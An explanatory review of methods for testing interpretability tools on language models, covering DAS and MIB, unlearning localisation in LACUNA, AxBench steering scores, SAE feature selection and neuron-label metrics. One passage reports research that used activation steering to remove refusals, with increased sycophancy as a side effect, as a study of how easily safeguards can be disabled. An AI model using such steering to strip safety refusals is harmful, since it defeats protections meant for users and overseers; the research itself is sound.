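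### How DAS learns where to swap

An activation is a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers. A variable might correspond to a direction, which is a weighted sum of those numbers, or to a subspace spanned by several directions, rather than to any single number. Distributed alignment search (DAS) learns such a subspace.

DAS starts with random directions r₁, r₂, … at right angles to each other, each of length 1. For every training pair, it swaps the part of the activation that lies along those directions:

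h′ = h_b + Σᵢ [rᵢ · (h_c − h_b)] rᵢ,

where h_b is the activation on the base input, h_c is the activation on the counterfactual, and h′ replaces h_b. The algorithm supplies the answer that the model ought to give after the swap. DAS then adjusts the directions, but not the model, to make that answer more likely. After many pairs, the researchers measure IIA on pairs that DAS did not train on.

So DAS has supervision that an SAE lacks. An SAE learns its features from activations, with no training signal about carried digits, and MIB then separately selects the features that work best for the variable. MIB selects neurons in the same way, counting any single number in an activation as a neuron. The crudest method swaps the whole activation.

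The table shows some of the results. Each cell gives the average IIA over the model's layers, in per cent, followed by the best layer's IIA in brackets.

| Method | Position of the right option, Llama-3.1 | City's continent, Gemma-2 | City's country, Gemma-2 | Carried digit, Llama-3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAS | 77 (91) | 75 (85) | 57 (67) | 54 (65) |
| Selected neurons | 66 (73) | 66 (71) | 53 (65) | 47 (58) |
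| Selected SAE features | 58 (65) | 64 (72) | 49 (56) | 38 (55) |
| Whole activation | 46 (68) | 48 (62) | 49 (57) | 35 (45) |

DAS has the highest average in all four columns, which is not very surprising, since it is the only method that builds its directions to pass this test. The comparison between neurons and SAE features is more informative, because both go through the same selection. SAE features have the lower average in every column, and Mueller and colleagues conclude that these features are no better than neurons for locating known variables.

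The first column comes from the multiple-choice questions about colours. The hypothesis is that the model first finds the right option's position in the list and then looks up its letter. Suppose the right answer is the fourth option, D, in the base question and the second option, Q, in the counterfactual. Swapping in the counterfactual's position should make the model answer B, the second letter in the base question. Swapping in the counterfactual's letter should make it answer Q. Pairs like this separate two variables that would otherwise change together.

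Swapping the whole activation scores 100% for the letter itself in the best layer of both Llama and Gemma. By the later layers, the activation at the end of the prompt probably contains the chosen answer, so swapping all of it also swaps the letter. The test correctly locates the letter, but only to a layer and a word.

DAS did much worse on the carried digit. In Gemma, it averaged 31% and reached only 35% in its best layer, which Mueller and colleagues regard as chance. Llama's 65% is better, but not far above what copying everything could score on these pairs. Mueller and colleagues suggest the models differ because Llama reads a two-digit number as one unit and Gemma reads it digit by digit. Perhaps neither model carries digits the way people do, or perhaps they do but represent the carried digit in a form that directions can't capture.

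The names task needs a different score because its proposed algorithm predicts how strongly GPT-2 prefers one name over another, not just which name it picks. MIB uses the squared difference between the predicted and actual preferences, so lower is better. For the position of the repeated name, DAS scored 2.20 and selected neurons scored 2.22, so learning new directions hardly helped. It helped more for the identity of that name, where DAS scored 2.08 and selected neurons scored 2.35.

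### Changing one attribute without the others

The city columns come from RAVEL (Resolving Attribute–Value Entanglements in Language Models), an earlier benchmark that MIB partly incorporates. It covers a city's country, continent and language. To test the part of an activation that supposedly holds the country, we replace its value for Paris with its value for Tokyo. The model should then place Paris in Japan, but it should still complete "Paris is on the continent of" with "Europe" and say that people there speak French.

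MIB balances the prompts so that half ask about the swapped attribute and half ask about another one. Swapping the whole activation should get the first half right and the second half wrong, and changing nothing should do the opposite, so either would score about 50%. In practice, swapping the whole activation averages between 45% and 53%. DAS's average of 57% for countries in Gemma is therefore only a small improvement, but its 75% for continents is a substantial one.

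A localisation claim needs this second half of the test because "this subspace holds the country" normally means that it holds the country and not everything else about the city. If we tested only whether the country changed, the whole activation would pass, and we would learn very little about where in the activation the country is.

RAVEL treats the attributes as separate variables, but a model could work out the continent from the country. Changing the country would then change the continent too, and this would count as a failure even if the researchers had located the country representation exactly. A low score may therefore mean that the proposed algorithm misrepresents how the attributes depend on each other.

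### When the mapping does the work

If a model doesn't store a variable along fixed directions, DAS may miss it. One remedy is a more flexible mapping between the activation and the variable. Hirlimann and colleagues, the only team in this track of the 2025 BlackboxNLP competition, tried two extensions of DAS. One passes the features through a nonlinear function, and the other also adds a small neural network.

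Arad and colleagues report clear gains on RAVEL. For Llama, the simpler extension raised the average for countries from 58% to 70% and the best layer's score from 64% to 79%. The averages for continents and languages each rose by nine points. The version with the extra network did no better on these attributes, but slightly better on some of the colour questions. For the carried digit, the simpler extension averaged 53%, compared with 54% for ordinary DAS, and both reached 65% in their best layer.

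A more flexible mapping can raise the score even when there is no variable to find, so the gains may not reflect progress in finding variables. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove that an unrestricted mapping can align practically any network with any algorithm for a task that the network solves.

The proof relies on two properties that large models seem to have, at least approximately. Different inputs leave different activations in every layer, and for every possible answer, each layer has some activation that would produce it. The first property means that an unlimited mapping can recover the input from the activation and calculate the carried digit from it, even if the network never does. The second means that after the swap, the mapping can translate the result into an activation that makes the network output 32. The mapping has then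 done the addition, and the network has only printed the answer. (The theorem also assumes that the possible inputs are countable and that the network has enough units, in the right order, to match the algorithm's steps.)

A proof that such a mapping exists doesn't show that anyone could learn it from a limited number of examples, so Sutter and colleagues trained some mappings to find out. Their first network had three layers and was meant to answer yes if two pairs of inputs both matched or neither did. With linear mappings like those in DAS, the scores fell sharply in the third layer, which suggested that the results of the two comparisons were easier to find in the earlier layers. With flexible mappings, the scores were nearly perfect in every layer, so they no longer showed the difference between layers that localisation studies are meant to detect.

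On the names task, flexible mappings scored 100% for untrained Pythia language models with random weights. They also aligned the algorithm with two small trained models that can't do the task. An untrained model has not learned how sentences with two names work, so the mapping must have supplied that knowledge.

The competition's gains may still be real. Arad and colleagues describe the extra network as operating only during training. If so, the final mapping is much less flexible than the ones Sutter and colleagues used. If the simpler extension could invent any variable it was trained to find, we might have expected it to score better on the carried digit. But the competition did not include an untrained model for comparison, and Arad and colleagues, who cite the theorem, ask for more checks that the variables are really in the model.

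### What limit would make the score meaningful

Researchers usually allow only linear mappings, which work with directions and can't store a separate answer for each input. In the largest Pythia model that Sutter and colleagues tested, linear scores rose during training roughly as the model learned the task, whereas the most flexible mapping scored nearly 100% throughout. But the linear score was sometimes higher than the model's accuracy, so the mapping may still have contributed a little to the score.

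However, a linear test can miss variables that a model represents non-linearly. Small recurrent networks, for example, have learned to store sequences in "onion" representations, where the size of an activation carries part of the information. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) mentions this case but reports that nobody then knew of a causal variable with a non-linear representation in a pretrained large language model. Restricting tests to linear representations may therefore exclude few real variables in such models, but most methods in use had been linear, so they would not have found many exceptions.

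A linear mapping can still pass the test for the wrong reason. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) begins with a rule that no competent model of English follows, in which masculine subjects take singular verbs and feminine subjects take plural ones. Suppose one neuron in a model encodes the subject's gender, as −2 for masculine or 2 for feminine, and another encodes its grammatical number, as −1 for singular or 1 for plural. Only the second neuron affects the verb. "The man next to the counter" then gives (−2, −1), and "The woman next to the counter" gives (2, −1).

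Suppose we now swap along the diagonal between the two neurons. The activations differ by (4, 0), and the diagonal part of that difference is (2, 2). Adding it to the first activation gives (0, 1), so the model continues "The man next to the counter" with "are". The model never uses gender to choose the verb, but the swap makes it look as if it does. If gender were −1 or 1 instead, the second neuron would reach only 0, and the mapping would have to stretch the difference to get the same result. Ordinary DAS can rotate an activation but not stretch it.

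*Parasite Features* therefore allows a little stretching, in just two dimensions. These mappings imposed the false gender rule on a Pythia model and appeared to find the carried digit in Llama-3.1, where ordinary DAS had mostly failed. Yet when the researchers removed the two dimensions from the activation, Llama still got 98.8% of its additions right, compared with 99.1% before and about the same after removing random dimensions. Other parts of the model may have compensated, so this doesn't prove that the two dimensions are unused.

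Within the two dimensions, the direction that distinguished sums that carry from sums that don't was at right angles to the direction that changed the answer by ten, which is a second sign that the result was spurious. For real subject-verb agreement, the two directions roughly coincided. The researchers could also train the mapping so that the carry signal changed the answer by amounts other than ten, although a real carry could only change it by ten. They prove a similar result for pure rotations, under stricter conditions, so ordinary DAS can also give spurious results. A normally inactive pathway, like h3 in the toy network, can produce the same kind of false success.

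No fixed limit on the mapping seems to be enough, then. Sutter and colleagues recommended in 2025 that researchers decide case by case and use linear mappings if they have reason to expect linear representations. A more practical requirement is that the mapping should fail when there is nothing to find. Researchers can train the same kind of mapping on a model with random weights and on a nonsense variable such as the gender rule. If it scores 90% there, then a score of 90% for the carried digit is no evidence that the digit has been located, whether the mapping is linear or not. They should also test the mapping on unfamiliar inputs. Sutter and colleagues' flexible mapping did badly when they trained it on one set of names and tested it on another.

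*When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out that two systems can match under every corresponding intervention without this showing where the network represents each variable. To support a localisation claim, researchers also have to assign each variable its own separate part of the network.

### Facts stored in weights

A model's weights store information from training, such as a person's email address, that companies may need to remove for privacy. Research on how to remove it is called unlearning. Several methods first try to find the weights that hold a fact and then change only those.

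Checking whether a method has found the right weights is difficult. Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026) object in *LACUNA* that comparing a new method's choices with those of a trusted localisation method is circular, because it measures only whether the two agree. Both could be wrong, for example because both favour neurons that are active on most texts. *LACUNA* cites earlier work which found that the neurons picked out for one memorised passage were largely the same as those picked out for others.

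LACUNA, published in July 2026, avoids the problem by choosing where the facts will be stored before training the model on them. Boglioni and colleagues started with two existing language models, with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters. They divided 1,200 fictional people into six groups and assigned each group its own random 5% of the eligible weights, which excluded those in the last two blocks, the input embeddings and the normalisation layers. They then continued training the models on a mixture of ordinary text and text about these people. Ordinary text could change any weight, but text about a person could change only the weights assigned to that person's group.

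The researchers then briefly trained the last two blocks on 150 of the people so that the models would answer questions about personal details. Of the remaining people, they kept only those whose details the models had memorised. They drew the people to be forgotten from three groups and the people to be remembered from the other three. The models did about as well on general tests as before, so the unusual training had not seriously damaged them.

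The test compares the weights before and after unlearning. Each weight gets a score for how much it changed, or for how far unlearning reversed the change made by training on the fictional people. The test calculates precision like the AUROC for known circuits, with the weights of the groups to be forgotten in place of the circuit's connections. Chance is again 0.5. Boglioni and colleagues tried several ways of scoring the changes and reported the best result for each method.

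They tested three existing methods:

- **SimNPO** trains the model not to give the unwanted answers and can change any weight.
- **AlphaEdit** changes parts of the early and middle layers that earlier research had linked to stored facts, while trying to leave other facts alone.
- **MemFlex** uses gradients to choose modules where the facts to forget and the facts to keep pull the weights in different directions.

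For comparison, they also gave a simple unlearning method the true locations and let it change only those weights. They called this version OracleGrad.

For email addresses in the smaller model, SimNPO had the highest precision of the three existing methods, at 0.515. OracleGrad scored 0.915, presumably falling short of 1 because it left some of the right weights almost unchanged. Yet SimNPO was nearly as good as OracleGrad at making the model stop giving the addresses, so anyone looking only at the model's answers could have concluded that SimNPO had removed the addresses from the weights that held them.

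Boglioni and colleagues then tried to recover the details that the edits were meant to remove. They trained the edited models to answer questions about other fictional people, then prompted them up to 200 times for those details. The models leaked many email addresses after AlphaEdit or MemFlex, fewer after SimNPO and fewest after OracleGrad. The researchers take this as evidence that precise changes erase facts more thoroughly. That may be right, but precision is evidently not the only thing that matters. SimNPO was almost as imprecise as AlphaEdit and MemFlex but much more robust, and for phone numbers and driving licences it resisted the attack as well as OracleGrad did.

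The low scores also mean different things for different methods. SimNPO isn't meant to locate facts, so its score of 0.515 shows only that it makes widespread changes. AlphaEdit and MemFlex rely on localisation, but LACUNA is an especially hard test for them. Its locations are scattered at random, so about 15% of the weights in every eligible component belong to the groups to be forgotten. A method that chooses whole components can therefore do little better than chance, even if ordinary models concentrate facts in particular components. Boglioni and colleagues found that AlphaEdit and MemFlex were no more precise within the components they changed.

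Nobody knows whether ordinary models store facts in a few weights or spread them widely. Boglioni and colleagues acknowledge that a fact may often have no compact location. They suggest using the same method in real training for sensitive data, confining it to chosen weights from the start.

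## Testing control of model behaviour

LACUNA scored unlearning methods on whether they changed the right weights. If the goal is only to change a model's behaviour, the location of the change doesn't matter, and a test can measure the outputs alone. But the test has to measure more than whether the intended change occurred.

Suppose a travel company steers its chatbot to recommend trains more often. The company needs to know whether the chatbot does so and still answers customers' questions in fluent English. Steering may also have changed unrelated behaviour, such as how readily the chatbot agrees with a customer who is wrong. It may increase train recommendations for city breaks but reduce them for ski holidays. A one-line instruction might have worked better, as might fine-tuning, which means training the model further on examples of the desired behaviour.

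AxBench, a 2025 benchmark, measures whether a method produces the intended change, whether the output stays fluent and relevant, and how the method compares with prompting and fine-tuning. Side effects and reliability need other tests.

### How AxBench works

*AXBENCH* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) tested methods on 500 concepts at each of two layers in two Google models, Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. The concepts came from a public list of labels for the models' SAE features. This gives SAEs a small advantage, because every concept tested has a feature that supposedly represents it, while a concept that a user chooses may not.

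For each concept, GPT-4o-mini wrote the positive examples by working the concept into replies to various instructions. The negative examples are ordinary replies from the Gemma model. Methods that need training got 144 examples per concept, half of them positive.

AxBench has two scores. The detection score is again AUROC, which here measures how well a method ranks passages that contain the concept above those that don't. The test uses about 72 new passages, some of them deliberately difficult because they use a related word in a different sense. For example, a test for riverbanks might include a passage about savings banks.

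For the steering score, the model answers general instructions while the method pushes it towards the concept. A language model then rates each answer 0, 1 or 2 on three questions: whether it includes the concept, whether it relates to the instruction, and whether it is fluent. AxBench combines the ratings with a harmonic mean:

score = 3 ÷ (1/concept + 1/instruction + 1/fluency),

or 0 if any rating is 0. Ratings of 2, 1 and 1 give 3 ÷ (½ + 1 + 1) = 1.2, while ratings of 2, 2 and 0 give 0. An ordinary average would be 1.33 in both cases. The harmonic mean therefore treats an answer that fails completely on one count as worthless, however good it is otherwise. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, give an example in which a model steered towards "China" was asked what to visit in Montgomery, Alabama. It wrote a guide to Beijing, which got 2 for the concept, 1 for fluency and 0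 for the instruction, so the overall score was 0.

Any steering method also needs a strength, and the best strength varies. Wu and colleagues tried 14 strengths for every concept, chose the one that scored best on five instructions, and reported its score on five others.

### Good detectors that steer badly

The table gives each method's average over the four layers, except for full fine-tuning, which Wu and colleagues ran only on the smaller model and on 20 concepts.

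| Method | How it works | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | Asks a language model to rate the passage, or adds an instruction to the prompt | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoReFT | Fine-tunes a small edit to the activations | – | 0.741 |
| Full fine-tuning | Retrains all the weights | – | 0.676 |
| LoRA | Fine-tunes a small set of added weights | – | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1 | Learns one direction for both detection and steering | 0.938 | 0.543 |
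| DiffMean | Subtracts average activations without the concept from averages with it | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE | Uses the feature whose label is the concept | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE-A | Uses the feature that best separates the training examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| LAT | Finds the main direction of difference between random pairs of activations | 0.712 | 0.127 |
| PCA | Finds the direction in which activations for the concept vary most | 0.652 | 0.105 |
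| Probe | Uses the direction of a linear classifier | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Supervised steering vector | Learns a vector that makes the positive examples more likely | 0.912 | 0.026 |
| Bag of words | Counts words in the passage and ignores the model | 0.914 | – |
| Integrated gradients | Traces a classifier's verdict back to individual words | 0.426 | – |
| Input × gradient | A simpler version of the same idea | 0.246 | – |

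DiffMean, the probe and ReFT-r1 are statistically tied for first place in detection, but in steering ReFT-r1 scores more than twice as high as DiffMean and over five times as high as the probe. The probe also steers worse than the SAE, which is far behind it in detection. SAE-A, which chooses the SAE feature by how well it detects the concept, raises the detection score from 0.695 to 0.917 but slightly lowers the steering score. These detection scores are therefore a poor guide to choosing a steering method. Whether the direction that detects a concept should also be the one that steers towards it is a separate question about the geometry of activations.

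A high score in the detection column is weak evidence that a method has found something about the model. Bag of words scores 0.914 without using the model, so much of the test can be solved from the vocabulary of the synthetic passages.

The steering scores are low in absolute terms. An answer with no zero rating scores at least 1, so the SAE's average of 0.165 means at most about one answer in six avoided a zero. Prompting scored 0.70 to 0.73 on the smaller model and about 1.07 on the larger one. ReFT-r1 came close to prompting at the earlier layer of the smaller model, with 0.633 against 0.698, but scored only 0.630 and 0.401 on the larger model.

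Stronger steering doesn't solve this. For every method, it made answers less relevant to the instruction. In earlier layers, it also lowered the concept rating once the strength passed a certain point.

### Choosing features by what they do to the output

Wu and colleagues concluded that SAEs were not competitive on either test. In *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) replied that most of the features used for steering in the benchmark were the wrong ones. People usually label a feature by reading the texts that activate it, but a feature that responds to a word in the input may have little influence on which words the model produces.

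To separate these roles, they gave each feature two scores. Both use the logit lens, which applies the model's final step to a direction in the activations to find the words that direction makes most likely. This gives a list of 20 words or word fragments for each feature.

- The input score is the share of the words that most strongly activate the feature that are also on its list.
- The output score measures whether turning the feature up makes the model produce a word from the list. The researchers give the model a neutral opening, "In my experience,", amplify the feature, and record how much the probability of the highest-ranked word on the list rises, with a small adjustment for its rank.

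A feature in layer 8 of one Gemma model had an input score of 0.82 for forms of "primary" and an output score of almost zero. Moderate steering had no recognisable effect, and strong steering produced "school school school", as if the previous word had been "primary". A feature for "hair" in layer 22 had an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81. When steered with this feature, the model continued "She saw a" by describing a girl whose hair was a mess. Most features scored high on at most one measure. Input scores were highest in the first half of the model, and output scores were highest in the last third.

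Keeping only features with high output scores roughly doubled how often the steered text contained words from those features' lists, while removing random features had no significant effect. That comparison is partly circular, because the output score measures whether the feature promotes a word from the same list. The rerun of AxBench is better evidence, because its judge rates the text against the feature's published label.

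| Steering score, Gemma-2-9B | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| SAE, as AxBench reported it | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| SAE, rerun without a filter | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| SAE, rerun with output scores of at least 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 |
| ReFT-r1, as AxBench reported it | 0.630 | 0.401 |
| Prompting, as AxBench reported it | 1.075 | 1.072 |

Arad and colleagues describe this as a nearly threefold improvement over AxBench. But the SAE scores had already risen before they removed any features. Other differences between the two tests account for about three quarters of the increase at layer 31 and a little under a third at layer 20. The filter accounts for the change from the second row to the third, which nearly doubled the score at layer 20 and raised it by about a fifth at layer 31.

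Arad and colleagues also used a different judge, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and drew most of the instructions from other collections. They averaged each rating over the five test answers before taking the harmonic mean, whereas AxBench scores every answer separately. Averaging first can raise a score but never lower it. Suppose one answer gets 2 for the concept, 0 for the instruction and 2 for fluency, and another gets 0, 2 and 2. AxBench gives both answers 0. Averaging first gives ratings of 1, 1 and 2, and a score of 1.2, although neither answer both expressed the concept and followed the instruction.

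The scores for ReFT-r1 and prompting come from the original paper, so they did not benefit from these changes. The filtered SAE score also covers only the concepts whose features passed the filter, while the other methods were scored on all 500. So the table doesn't establish that a filtered SAE beats ReFT-r1 at layer 31, but it does support the narrower claim that a feature's effect on the output helps predict whether it will steer the model. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) also reports that choosing the features most strongly correlated with a behaviour is suboptimal for steering.

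### Choosing better labels

Jørgensen and Hansen's reply, from May 2026, is subtitled "Actually, Sparse Autoencoders *can* outperform simple baselines". They replaced feature descriptions written by a language model with the topic tags, such as "baseball", that Stack Exchange users give their questions. They collected posts from 11 Stack Exchange forums and looked for features that were active in posts with a given tag and mostly inactive in others. They then dropped rare tags and features with low output scores, and kept the 50 best pairs of feature and tag from each forum.

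On several forums, these features steered Gemma-2-9B about as well as LoRA had in AxBench, which would put them near 0.6. Jørgensen and Hansen tuned their procedure on one layer and seven of the forums, but also tested it on another layer and four other forums. They acknowledge that steering still fell short of prompting.

As a check, they also steered with 100 random features using the original labels. The results were largely consistent with AxBench, so the check gave no evidence that Wu and colleagues had measured SAEs incorrectly. The papers' findings seem compatible because a typical feature with its published label steers badly, while a carefully selected one with a better label can steer much better.

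The claim that SAE steering outperforms simple baselines is harder to assess, because it rests on comparing SAE scores on popular Stack Exchange topics with other methods' scores on AxBench's concepts, many of which are obscure. Prompting also scored higher on the new topics than on AxBench's, which suggests that the new topics are easier. DiffMean might have improved too, but Jørgensen and Hansen didn't run it on them. The fairest comparison is therefore between steering and prompting on the same topics, where prompting scored higher. The gap was small on the concept rating alone, so steering's lower score came mostly from fluency or relevance.

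The two replies differ on how much the output score matters. Arad and colleagues consider it the main reason for their improvement, but Jørgensen and Hansen's results were only modestly worse without it. Perhaps their other filters had already removed most of the features that don't affect the output.

Another of Jørgensen and Hansen's explanations for the original result is less convincing. They say that AxBench used one strength for all features and that choosing it separately for each feature is fairer, but Wu and colleagues report that they did choose the strength separately for each concept. Jørgensen and Hansen's choice is probably a little more reliable, because they had 20 answers per feature instead of ten.

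Jørgensen and Hansen also suggest that prompting is an unfair baseline, since developers train these models to follow instructions. Whether that matters depends on what the steering is for. The travel company has no reason to care about fairness and should use whatever works. A researcher who wants to know whether a feature is related to baseball can learn that by steering with it, even if a prompt would produce more text about baseball. They mainly recommend SAEs for this second use, and describe steering as "*controlled* damage" to the model.

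All these scores come from a language model acting as judge, which makes mistakes. It gave a concept score of 0 to a model steered towards ornithology that wrote a biography of Walt Disney in which he "started life as a rather plain, mousey-looking bird" and grew up among finches. If such errors were equally common for every method, they would lower the scores without changing the methods' ranking. In a small trial with students, Jørgensen and Hansen found no clear evidence that the judge favoured one method, although the students gave somewhat higher ratings on some questions.

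### What a method gives up to succeed

A single score at the best intervention strength doesn't show how much the method reduced output quality. In *Towards Unifying Interpretability and Control*, Bhalla, Srinivas and colleagues (2024) therefore measured success and quality separately at many strengths.

The test uses ten simple targets, such as "yoga", "coffee" and "San Francisco", and 210 open-ended prompts, such as "What is your favorite dad joke?". Nearly any target can fit into a sensible answer to these prompts, unlike an answer to a request to solve an integral. The test is deliberately easy, to give something like an upper limit on what the methods can do. The intervention success rate is the share of outputs that contain the target word. A language model rates coherence, which covers grammar, consistency and relevance to the prompt.

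Strengths are not directly comparable between methods, because a setting of 2 can mean a large change for one and a small change for another. Bhalla and colleagues instead used the normalised edit distance,

‖x′ − x‖ ÷ ‖x‖,

where x is the original activation and x′ is the edited one. A distance of 0.5 means that the change is half as long as the activation itself. For an SAE, the distance is above zero even if nobody changes a feature, because the SAE never reconstructs the activation perfectly.

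The success rate should be reported with the coherence score. At one steering strength, a model steered towards yoga said its favourite song was "Yoga, Yoga, Yoga" by Yoga Yoga Yoga. This answer counts as a success but scored only 3 for coherence, compared with 7 for an answer that mentioned yoga retreats in Costa Rica.

Across four models, from GPT-2 Small to Llama-3-8B, steering through the logit lens or a refined version of it called the tuned lens generally worked better than using SAEs, probes or ordinary steering vectors. The two lens methods raise the score of a chosen word and translate the change back into an activation. They reached success rates of about 0.5 and 0.6 while keeping coherence within one standard deviation of normal. The other three methods needed larger edits and lost more coherence, even though every probe had classified its training and test sentences perfectly.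 Prompting beat all of these methods on the three models that could follow instructions.

The lens methods had an advantage here, since each of their features is a word and the test measures whether the model produces that word. The test is less suited to broader targets. When Bhalla and colleagues tried to steer models towards religious language, gendered language or French, no internal method worked consistently well, and the logit lens had no feature for French at all. Prompting was usually best again. One attempt to steer towards religion produced the claim that the piano "is actually a Christian Muslim", which uses religious words but makes no sense.

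The coherence ratings are more trustworthy than many automatic scores. People rated 100 outputs from each model without knowing how the outputs were produced, and the correlations between their ratings and the judge's ranged from 0.71 to 0.94.

### Measuring side effects

Neither AxBench nor the coherence score would reveal that the travel chatbot had become more flattering. Detecting this requires a test for flattery. In *SteeringSafety*, Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2025) tested steered models for a range of behaviours relevant to safety. They steered three models to refuse less, hallucinate less or show less social bias, then ran 18 sets of tests covering these behaviours and others, including reasoning, moral judgement, political views and sycophancy (agreeing with users uncritically).

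They measured two quantities, where "before" and "after" are a model's scores on a test, between 0 and 1:

effectiveness = average of (after − before) ÷ (1 − before), over tests of the target behaviour

entanglement = √(average of (after − before)²), over tests of everything else.

Effectiveness is the share of the possible improvement that the method achieved. Going from 0.6 to 0.8 counts as 0.5, and so does going from 0.9 to 0.95. Entanglement is the root mean square of the changes in other scores, so rises and falls can't cancel out. If three other scores change by +0.1, −0.1 and 0, their average change is zero but the entanglement is about 0.08. Improvements in these scores also count, since they are equally unplanned.

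The most effective interventions removed refusals. Two methods achieved more than half of the possible change on Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B. Siu and colleagues tested this harmful change to see how easily steering can disable a safeguard. They didn't test increasing refusals because earlier work had found that it makes models refuse everything. For unsupported factual claims, two other methods improved Llama by about 50%, but no method helped Gemma-2-2B or Qwen much. Even successful attempts to reduce bias achieved less than 20% of the possible improvement, probably partly because the models already scored well.

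Steering hardly harmed reasoning, with entanglement below 2% throughout. A researcher who tested only reasoning for side effects would have reported that steering was nearly harmless. But removing refusals made models more sycophantic and more likely to prolong conversations. Reducing hallucination moved political answers by up to 28% to the left or 25% to the right, depending on the model. Two methods with the same target could also have different side effects. In Llama, both reduced unsupported claims, but one also reduced contradictions of the supplied text and the other increased them.

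Siu and colleagues also compare trade-offs by dividing effectiveness by entanglement. This ratio can be high even when a method has very little effect. In Qwen, LAT has a ratio of 8.4 for bias, where no method achieved a fifth of the possible improvement. DIM has a lower ratio, 4.6, for refusal, where it achieved more than half. Someone who wants to change a behaviour therefore needs to see effectiveness and entanglement separately.

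Some side effects can be avoided. By default, the researchers rejected any setting that changed the model's predictions on ordinary instructions by more than a fixed amount. Without this filter, steering often became more effective, but entanglement frequently more than doubled. Steering only when a prompt resembled the target cases reduced entanglement for refusal with little downside. This worked poorly for bias because prompts about bias looked too much like ordinary ones, so the intervention switched on when it shouldn't have.

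Testing more behaviours reveals more side effects. In *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026) defined 67 behaviours, from conciseness to detecting harmful intent, and scored all of them whenever they steered one. They did this in three models at five strengths each, and measured how much each score changed as the strength increased. Between 33% and 50% of the pairs tested showed a significant effect, or about 22 to 33 side effects per steered behaviour. The median effect was 0.20 to 0.25 on a four-point scale, while random directions changed scores by only about 0.007, so the effects come from the particular directions and not from disturbing the model in general.

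A single pattern, roughly a trade-off between elaborate and terse answers, accounts for about 64% of the variation, so a count of 30 side effects may exaggerate how many separate things have changed.

The side effects of steering are also hard to predict. In Gemma-3-4B, steering towards thoroughness made the model disclose more uncertainty, but steering towards disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. Measures of similarity between two steering vectors cannot predict this difference, because they give the same value in both directions. The best such measure explained at most 23% of the variation in side effects. Ong and colleagues did better with a method that estimates how a change will spread through later layers. For the side effects predicted to be largest, the method correctly predicted whether a behaviour would increase or decrease in 68% to 78% of cases, compared with 50% to 58%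 for always guessing the more common direction. The method could help people decide what to test first, but it is not accurate enough to replace the tests.

The judge was again a language model. A second model's judgements closely matched, but blind human ratings gave the same ordering as the judge on only four of fifteen headline behaviours, so the exact counts deserve less confidence than the general finding.

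### Reliability across prompts and models

An average can also hide prompts on which steering has the opposite of the intended effect. If a vector raises a behaviour by 2 points on half of the prompts and lowers it by 1 on the rest, the average is +0.5. *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) describes earlier research that found some concepts are "anti-steerable", meaning that the vector produces the reverse effect. The same research found that spurious biases account for a substantial part of how well steering works on individual inputs. For example, a vector made from multiple-choice examples might partly encode a preference for answering "A".

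Ong and colleagues set a minimum standard for this. They tested each vector in six kinds of situation, including coding, emotional support and borderline harmful requests. A vector passed only if it significantly changed its target behaviour in the right direction in at least one situation and never significantly changed it in the wrong direction. In two of the models, 52 of the 67 behaviours passed, and in the third, 47 did. The standard is not very demanding, since a vector can pass by working in only one of the six situations. The travel company would need to know how often steering works on its own customers' questions, so it would need to measure the share of prompts that moved the right way as well as the average change.

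Results may not transfer from one model to another. AxBench and the rerun by Arad and colleagues cover only Gemma-2 models. When Jørgensen and Hansen applied their procedure to Llama-3.1-8B, with a different set of SAEs, they could not steer the model well.

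## Testing descriptions of neurons, features and activations

Much of the dispute over steering with SAE features was about the features' labels. SAEs have far too many features for people to examine, so language models write most of the labels, and researchers need automatic ways to check them.

### Predicting when a neuron is active

The best-known check treats a label as a prediction. In 2023, Bills and colleagues at OpenAI used GPT-4 to label neurons in GPT-2 and scored the labels like this:

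1. A language model reads passages that strongly activate a neuron and writes a label, such as "pets".
2. A language model reads the label and some passages, and predicts how active the neuron is at each word.
3. The researchers correlate the predictions with the neuron's recorded activations.

This is known as simulation scoring, because the second step simulates the neuron. The score is the Pearson correlation,

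r = average of (a − ā)(p − p̄) ÷ (σₐσₚ),

where a is the actual activation, p is the prediction, ā and p̄ are their averages, and σₐ and σₚ are their standard deviations. It is 1 if the predictions rise and fall exactly in step with the activations, and 0 if there is no linear relation.

Other groups correlate ranks instead of values, use human raters, or have a model write new inputs that fit the label. In *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025) showed that nearly all these tests compare the same two lists: how active the unit is on each input, and whether the label applies to that input. They differ mainly in where the second list comes from and which metric compares the two.

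### Labels that are too broad or too narrow

The choice of metric matters a great deal. To adapt one of their examples, suppose that a neuron is active on only the 10 passages out of 1,000 that mention a pet. Five of those mention a dog. Another 10 passages mention animals that are not pets, so the label "animal" applies to 20.

Recall is the share of active passages that the label covers, which for "animal" is 10 ÷ 10 = 1. Precision is the share of covered passages on which the neuron is active, which is 10 ÷ 20 = 0.5. Intersection over union (IoU) is the number of passages that are both covered and active, divided by the number that are covered, active or both, which is also 10 ÷ 20 = 0.5.

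| Label | Recall | Precision | Accuracy | IoU | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| pet | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| animal | 1 | 0.5 | 0.99 | 0.5 | 0.70 |
| dog | 0.5 | 1 | 0.995 | 0.5 | 0.71 |

"Animal" and "pet" have the same recall, while "dog" and "pet" have the same precision. Accuracy differs little between the three labels, because the neuron is inactive on 99% of the passages and every label gets most of those right. In one very common test, people judge whether a label fits the inputs that most activate a neuron. This measures only recall, so "animal" would pass easily.

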